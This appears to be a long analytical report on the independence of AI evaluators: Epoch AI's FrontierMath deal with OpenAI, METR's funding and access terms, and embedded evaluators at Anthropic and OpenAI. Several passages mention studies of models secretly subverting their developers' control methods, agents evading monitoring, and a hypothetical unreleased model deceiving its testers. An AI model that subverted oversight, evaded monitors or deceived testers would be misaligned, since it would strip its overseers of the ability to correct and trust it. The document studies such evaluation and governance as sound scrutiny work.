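Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025. The released model solved around 10% of the problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. There was already a similar gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum essay from early 2025, compares OpenAI's 32% with Epoch's 11%.

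There are three innocent explanations for the gap between the o3 scores:

- Epoch tested a different model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a benchmark of its own, said that every released version of o3 was smaller in computing terms. An OpenAI employee said the company had adapted the released model for speed and everyday use.
- OpenAI may have allowed more computing time or used better software around the model. Glazer said its results came from far longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. Epoch itself raised its limit on the length of a model's work tenfold in November 2025, because models kept exceeding it.
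- The problems differed. OpenAI used a November 2024 set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290.

The third explanation can't account for the whole gap if the later set contained all of the earlier one. A model that solved 25% of the 180 earlier problems solved 45, so it would score above 15% on the set of 290 even if it failed every additional problem. The other two explanations probably matter more. BusinessGhana also notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score in line with Epoch's, so the company had not entirely hidden how much the headline figure depended on the settings.

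A better way to look for cheating is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives both sets of scores for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1 to 3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI commissioned afterwards.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems with solutions known to OpenAI | Score on these | Held-out problems | Score on these |
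|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the second column. It did better on them in Tiers 1 to 3 but much worse in Tier 4. Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were held out.

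These comparisons make large-scale cheating unlikely but could easily miss a small advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The held-out problems might also be harder or easier than the rest, which Epoch could check by running a rival's model on the same two groups. A result for GPT-5.4 Pro cannot show how o3 got its 25% in 2024. Nobody has shown that access to the problems inflated that score or any other, and OpenAI had the problems for only a few months before it announced o3.

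### Money, silence and access

Epoch took OpenAI's money, agreed not to disclose it, and gave OpenAI, but no other developer, access to the problems. Critics often treated these three separate acts as one offence.

The evidence that Epoch should not have taken OpenAI's money is weak. One forum commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Epoch needed money to pay the mathematicians. The payment did create a conflict of interest, since Epoch was hoping to please a client that went on to order more problems. Some organisations, such as METR, avoid this conflict by refusing such payments. But Epoch published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had advertised, which is not what one would expect if the money had influenced its judgement.

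Epoch was wrong to keep quiet about its ties to OpenAI, as it admits. Readers of a journal article with an undeclared tie can still examine its argument, but almost nobody outside could examine FrontierMath's problems, so people relied on Epoch's account of who had access to them. The silence also hurt the mathematicians who contributed. Some of them worried about the dangers of AI and, according to commenters, would not have helped OpenAI measure its progress. Others may have accepted lower pay because they thought they were working for a charity.

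OpenAI's privileged access is also undisputed, although there is no proof that the company misused it. The access would have been a problem even if Epoch had announced it from the start, because a developer can gain from a benchmark without training on it. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 20% on the kind of problems in a 100-problem test. Luck typically moves each score by about 4 points. If the company tests all 20 versions and announces the best score, that score will average about 27%, even though no version has seen an answer and none is better than the others. On new problems, the top-scoring version would average about 20%.

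A promise not to train on the problems would still allow this kind of selection. McAleese said that OpenAI had not used the data to guide development, which would rule it out, but outsiders cannot check this. One of the mathematicians doubted, for the same reason, that even a written promise would help much. Another commenter replied that breaking a written promise would at least be a serious legal risk if an employee later revealed it.

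### New rules for later tests

Epoch promised to tell the public about company funding and data access, and to tell contributors before they start work. It now discloses OpenAI's role on its FrontierMath pages. OpenAI can read all the questions in Tiers 1 to 3, so it could pay its own mathematicians to solve the ones whose answers Epoch withholds. The held-out set in Tier 4 is better protected because Epoch withholds both the questions and the answers for 20 of the 48 private problems.

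Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also names the companies Epoch has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out contracts under $30,000. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence over publishable work when it chooses partners, and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access. The page gives no amounts for the company contracts, so readers can't work out how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which is a further, though diluted, conflict of interest.

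Epoch ran two later company-backed tests on better terms. When xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It reported that Grok 4 had solved 2% of Tier 4. In 2026 Epoch tested a Google system on the same problems. According to Google's paper, *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time, but it had no limit on computing, so its score is hard to compare with others.

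Epoch has since built tests that depend much less on secrecy. In July 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the set. Epoch sells any buyer access to the programs that check proposed answers, and OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch. OpenAI can run those programs as often as it likes, but repeated attempts do less harm here because there is no known answer to memorise and a correct solution is a discovery however many tries it took.

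Another set, FrontierMath Erdős, uses published open problems and gives every model one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. Epoch AI says no model it had tested by late October 2026 had training data recent enough to include a solution. The fixed budget also avoids one of the problems that made the o3 scores hard to compare.

### Errors in the problems

The original benchmark also contained errors unrelated to OpenAI's access. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the remaining 338. Epoch's list of company work for 2026 includes a FrontierMath data audit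 for OpenAI.

Scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old percentages therefore understated what models could do but still ranked them fairly well. Secrecy helped the errors go unnoticed, since few outsiders could check the problems, but it was not the only cause. One of the few public sample problems contained a faulty formula for about four months before anyone reported it, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

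The errors could also help test for cheating. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the old answer key may have seen the key, or it may have made the same mistake as the problem's author. Epoch would therefore need to compare how often OpenAI's models and rival models matched the key's wrong answers.

### Terms for a commissioned benchmark

OpenAI might have refused stricter terms in 2024, and Epoch would then have had to find the money elsewhere or write fewer problems. But a developer also gains from a test that outsiders trust, because it can advertise a good score without anyone asking what it saw beforehand. A contract with these terms would have prevented most of the dispute:

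- Epoch may name the client from the day the contract begins. Before accepting work, each mathematician receives a written notice of who is paying, who will own the problems and who will see them.
- The client sees ten sample problems. Epoch runs all tests on the others, no more than twice for each model, and offers every developer the same service at the same price.
- If the client must have more access, Epoch first sets aside a random fifth of the problems, with their solutions, and later publishes separate scores for the two groups.
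- The client agrees in writing not to train on the problems or use them to choose between versions of a model. It logs every use of the files and lets an outside auditor read the log.
- Whenever the client announces a score, it states the version of the model, the computing budget, the set of problems and who ran the test.
- The fee is fixed in advance, and Epoch can publish any result without the client's approval.

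## METR, an evaluator that refuses company money but needs company access

The evaluator METR takes no payment from AI developers, but much of its work requires models and records that only they can provide. It studies whether the companies that build the most advanced AI agents could lose control of those agents. Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said that she wanted a neutral third party to develop tests for AI, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees.

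### Rules on money and conflicts

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and according to CNBC it took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

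METR's *Why donate?* extends the rule to donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of leading AI companies, which includes money an employee asks a charitable fund to send. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR was open to gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. Almost half of its budget could therefore have come from people whose shares might lose value after a critical report.

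Refusing company money does not remove the conflicts of interest of METR's staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that they include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also notes that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI over its economic research, has joined METR. A former employee may still own shares in the company, be married to someone who works there, or hold a grudge against it.

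In a written conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclosing any that remain. How much this protects readers depends on what counts as mitigation. Suppose an engineer who owns $500,000 of vested shares in the fictional Halden AI joins an evaluator. She could sell them, but shares in a private company are often hard to sell. She could stay out of all work on Halden, but a small evaluator might then lose the person who understands Halden's systems best. She would still have a conflict when assessing Halden's rivals, since a bad report on them could raise the value of her shares.

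Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, does charge companies. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in older industries. Apollo asks for market rates, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and recuses individuals who have conflicts. This approach makes companies pay for checks on their own products, but a client that dislikes a report can take both its fees and its access elsewhere, whereas a company that dislikes a METR report can withdraw only access.

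### Competing with company salaries

METR clearly has far more money than it had two years ago. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC (2026) examined. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months (METR, *Updates*). The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay the commitments over more than one year.

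METR had 20 employees in March 2024 and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's job advertisements at the time offered up to $503,000 a year. An older advertisement, from 2024 or before, offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000, though the jobs may not be equivalent.

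METR says that companies' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training. To judge those arguments, it needs people who could otherwise work for the companies, so it has to offer competitive pay. If 50 employees earned an average of $400,000, salaries alone would cost $20 million a year, well above the total contributions METR received in 2024. The companies therefore have a large effect on METR's costs without giving it any money. They can also offer shares, which a non-profit cannot.

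### Free models and confidential information

The companies do give METR in-kind (non-cash) support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access to models and free tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process, and developers charge for them by the million. METR calls the quantity "significant" but gives no dollar value. It uses the tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, so they reduce its everyday costs. In its earlier appeal, METR listed free access among its conflicting incentives.

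METR could probably afford to pay for the public models. Suppose one evaluation runs 200 test tasks ten times each, and each run uses 5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, those 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, and twenty such evaluations a year would cost $2 million. Paying would end one of METR's ties to the industry. Otherwise, METR could at least publish the value of what it receives from each company.

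METR also needs access to a developer's unreleased models, their unedited reasoning and the developer's internal incident records. Donor money cannot buy this access, and the developer can refuse to grant it.

In return, METR has to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few of its staff may see, and METR uses codenames for developers. The policy covers METR's funding and relationships with companies as well as technical secrets, so some facts that would help outsiders judge its independence may be confidential. METR could also lose its access if information leaked. In August 2026, it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

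### From informal tests to the Frontier Risk Report

METR had very little power in its first tests of company models. In a 2024 statement, METR said it should not be considered to have audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of them, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release.

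By 2025 companies were sharing more information with METR. That October METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted text and commented on the passages Anthropic planned to remove. But Anthropic had assembled the evidence and written the argument, and METR's task was to criticise them.

METR did its own assessment for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on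 negotiating the agreements.

| Term | Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | For GPT-4, several early versions but not the final one, and no further training allowed | The most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning |
| Publication | No right to disclose findings | No company approval needed for the public report |
| Confidential facts | All under confidentiality agreements | Each company could redact or anonymise its own |
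| METR's description | Not "meaningful oversight or accountability" | "Not designed to provide robust accountability" |

METR sent the companies a draft of the report a week before publication, as a courtesy. It made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments, but the companies could not block publication.

A company could, however, withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, and it received its private report before it had to decide. If five companies joined such a project and one learned from its private report that its monitoring barely worked, it could withdraw, and the public report would describe only the other four. Every sentence in the public report might be true, but readers would get too favourable a picture of the industry. They also couldn't tell the company that left from one that never took part.

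The right to redact limited what METR could say even about companies that stayed. A company has no veto over the report as a whole, but if the only proof of a problem is an internal record, the company can keep that proof out. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It admits that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any notice in the text.

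METR also says its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. Avoiding comparisons may have made it easier for all four companies to take part, but it also meant that the most careful company got no credit with its customers and the least careful was spared embarrassment.

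### METR's defence

METR stands by its conclusions and says the terms improved on earlier ones, which they plainly did. In the early tests, METR could publish nothing without permission, but in 2026 it published an assessment of four large companies that none of them had the right to block. METR also disclosed the arrangement's weaknesses in a footnote to the summary, and critics have drawn on that footnote.

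The first claim is harder to assess, because by standing by a report METR vouches for what is in it, and readers also need to know what was left out. Cutting weak, marginal claims is ordinary good editing. It introduces bias only if flattering claims are held to a lower standard. Suppose a draft contains ten weak remarks in a company's favour and ten against it. If the evaluator cuts all ten critical remarks but only four favourable ones, the report is too favourable to the company even though it contains no serious error. METR could check for this by logging whether each removed claim favoured the company or counted against it, then publishing the totals without naming companies.

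METR's other work suggests that it is willing to criticise its partners. On 8 May 2026, eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report came out, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automating AI research. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose sample size, wording and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk. METR has also reported weaknesses that its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

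Anthropic kept working with METR. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and in October a six-person METR team received employee-level access at the company, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. This is evidence against the fear that one critical report ends a relationship, but Anthropic had invited the criticism, and a developer that would react badly may never ask for a review.

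The May review also had limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in a later assessment of Anthropic, METR told readers that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted. This warning is useful, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

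METR also has a reason to impress its donors. Its *Progress Report* (2026), written for supporters, calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date and does not mention the silent exit. The praise may be deserved, since there were few competitors, but readers also need the footnote to decide how far to trust the assessment.

### A harsh report or another year of access

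Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator that charges nothing but needs company access faces a similar problem, even if it cares only about informing the public.

Suppose an evaluator finds that Halden AI's monitoring misses many dangerous actions by its agents. A full report would be worth 10 points to the public. A softened report, which describes the problem in general terms, would be worth 7. The evaluator thinks Halden would be 50% likely to invite it back next year after the full report and 90% likely after the softened one. It plans to report fully next year, so another year of access would be worth 10 points.

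- The full report is worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points.
- The softened report is worth 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16 points.

Softening the wording scores higher, although nobody has offered money or made a threat. It raises the chance of access by 0.4, and access is worth 10 points, so the gain is 4 points, against a loss to the public of 3. In general, softening scores higher whenever the increase in the chance of access, multiplied by the value of that access, exceeds what the public loses.

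Next year the evaluator will face the same choice, and it may again put off a full report. If the odds stay the same, an evaluator that always softens its reports can expect ten years of access, worth 70 points, while one that always reports fully can expect two years, worth 20. Patient, public-spirited evaluators are therefore especially likely to be tempted to soften. The calculation assumes that softened reports keep their value, but they would lose it if readers came to suspect that every mild report had been softened.

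If publicity would make Halden look bad for dropping its critic, the chance of an invitation after a full report might rise from 50% to 80%. The full report would then be worth 18 points, while the softened one would still be worth 16. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators, so excluding one would now be more embarrassing. The chance of an invitation is lower when a company can leave without explaining why.

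### What a legal right of access would change

Now suppose the law gives the evaluator access to Halden's internal models and records every year, whatever the evaluator publishes. The evaluator still has a 5% chance of missing next year's evaluation, perhaps because it cannot find enough staff.

| Choice this year | Total value if Halden decides on access | Total value with a legal right |
|---|---|---|
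| Full report | 15 | 19.5 |
| Softened report | 16 | 16.5 |

If the evaluator had a legal right to access, softening its reports would no longer improve its chance of getting in, so it would only lose the 3 points. It could also refuse terms such as a silent exit, since it would no longer need to persuade the company to take part. The right would have to belong to the evaluator or to a public body that appoints it, because if Halden could choose a new evaluator each year, a reputation for mild reports would become valuable again.

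METR has no right of access to companies' models. According to the timetable in Founders Pledge (2026), the EU AI Office became the first regulator with binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. The American and British government institutes test models under voluntary arrangements with companies. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for government agencies that examine cyber capabilities to get up to 30 days of early access. METR can benefit from such powers only when it works for a public body. In 2024, it said that its plans for testing company models depended partly on whether governments would require access.

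A legal right to access could not secure everything METR gets from willing companies. A court can order a company to hand over a model and its records, but it can hardly make an engineer point out which records matter. METR credits company staff with substantial work on the 2026 pilot, and an Anthropic employee proposed letting METR attack the company's monitoring systems. Evaluators would still want this voluntary help, and a company could withdraw it after a harsh report. But if the law guaranteed the essentials and the extra help were worth only 2 points, an evaluator that softened its report to keep that help would gain 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points and lose 3.

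## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let private evaluators into their offices, though no law required them to. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and employees. By late November, the two companies had announced such arrangements with five organisations, on very different terms.

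### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September, in an essay that urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match him, and spoke of "employee-like access". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

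Days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It added that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before any testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. Most later disputes have been about those two conditions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that both companies signed in late September, did not settle them, since it lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not say how to carry it out.

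In the negotiations that followed, both companies asked for much more control than their pledges had suggested. Reuters reported that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. One source said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

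Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

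Neither answer contradicts the report outright. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights in some cases, and a developer without those rights can still change a text a great deal by deciding which facts are confidential. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said of evaluators' access that "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

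### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

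Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It belongs to the highest tier of consulting firms in Anthropic's partner programme, according to CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*. These firms earn money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models, so a report that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture consulting work as well as evaluation fees. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how businesses use AI. Accenture has a plain conflict of interest, even though it is large enough to survive losing one client, which a small evaluator might not be.

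METR's arrangement is different. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

| Term | Accenture (Faculty) | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Anthropic | METR |
| Other business with Anthropic | Consulting partner for Claude | Nothing commercial, but free use of models |
| Scope | Tests of models and safeguards, alignment assessments | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
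| Length | Investment planned over five years | No end date reported |
| Access | Still under discussion in October | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff |
| Right to publish | Still under discussion in October | Yes, Anthropic has no veto |
| Grounds for redaction | Still under discussion in October | Narrow categories fixed in advance |

METR's six-person team at Anthropic has company laptops and office space. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (internal design) of the models are off limits. If Anthropic redacts something, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal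 the redacted content.

Excluding architecture is awkward because it can determine how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it and after internal approval. Anthropic therefore decides when METR needs those details.

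The embedded team also can't share its work with the rest of METR, even with colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but if the team discovers a new way for agents to evade monitoring, it can't simply tell the METR staff who are testing OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic's three tiers

METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them as follows:

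- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and has published a pilot review of the chapter's predecessor. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

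A trial period makes some sense, since a new evaluator may misread unfamiliar data or handle secrets carelessly. But SecureBio has to please Anthropic while Anthropic can block its report, which adds to the temptation to soften its findings. Anthropic could reduce that temptation by judging new evaluators only on accuracy and security, and by letting them announce when it has blocked a report.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

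OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four evaluators: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Not reported; Apollo normally charges market rates | METR, which refuses company money | Transluce; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
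| Other business with OpenAI | Earlier joint research | Free use of models | None reported | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Scope | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
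| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Samples of models and records from that run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | "Deep access" to models and systems |
| Right to publish | Two reports | Under OpenAI's general policy, no approval of the full text | Yes, but no results on internal-only models | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
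| Grounds for redaction | Confidentiality, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Under OpenAI's general practice, confidentiality | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not reported |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Under the plan, six Apollo staff will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. They will check whether training rewards subversion, whether they can provoke it, whether it has happened in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

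Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, also include an unusual rule that Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the system's records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the report. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

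Transluce published its own terms on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the unredacted report. It is separate from OpenAI's management, though the foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI.

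The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit in Transluce's agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test, so a model can do harm before any customer uses it. If Transluce found that an unreleased model regularly deceived its testers, it could tell the committee but not the public. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, and letting Transluce publish such findings after a fixed delay would be a considerable improvement.

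In October METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's models, with private staff interviews and access to code comparable to an employee's. OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment of its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), within which METR will set its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is "less expansive" than METR's proposal (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

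Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. Its findings will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as outside scrutiny would be misleading.

None of the OpenAI pilots with a known length will finish before 2027. Transluce's six-week pilot runs until mid-January, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs until March at the earliest.

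### Disputes over redaction

Earlier work with both companies shows that redaction and editing can affect what the public reads. OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's August report on the Hugging Face break-in. The two non-profits also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from calling in evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls.

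That admission matters more than the redactions. Readers can see when a paragraph has been blacked out and take that into account, but they can't tell when a sentence has been softened or a finding has been moved from the summary to page 30. The simplest remedy would be for the evaluator to keep the draft it wrote before hearing from the company and publish it after a year, with trade secrets removed.

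In Anthropic's case, the dispute was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the same report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

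Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. An evaluator with access to the private figures could show how close the actual figure was to two, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access. Readers could see that METR disagreed with the company's wording, but Anthropic's redactions kept them from checking all of METR's reasons.

The exact grounds for redaction therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits them to narrow categories fixed in advance. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but OpenAI could cite the contract to ask it to remove almost any piece of evidence. Apollo's clause is better because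 it rules out redacting a finding simply for being unfavourable, although a company that wanted to hide one would probably give another reason.

### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and the number of signatories later passed 200. The letter says that an evaluator should not:

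- belong to a company that builds the most advanced AI, or be governed by one,
- have other significant commercial business with such companies,
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

It also calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

All five embedded evaluators seem to meet the condition on ownership, though Goodfire would have failed it if it had taken up OpenAI's reported interest. Accenture fails the condition on other business, and Goodfire probably does too if OpenAI is paying for its help with training. Apollo's earlier joint research with OpenAI may not count as commercial, but Apollo did study OpenAI's safety methods as a partner. Anyone who has spent a year improving a method with its owners may find it harder to report that it doesn't work.

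No one has reported a fee that depends on the findings. But a fixed fee satisfies the letter's wording even if the client will renew the contract only after a favorable report. Unpaid evaluators face a similar problem. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and SecureBio hopes for a higher tier.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions on control and access. Transluce has editorial control in principle, but it may not write about the models that worry safety researchers most, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. SecureBio needs permission to publish. Both companies still choose their evaluators, so either could retaliate by not inviting one back, without explaining why.

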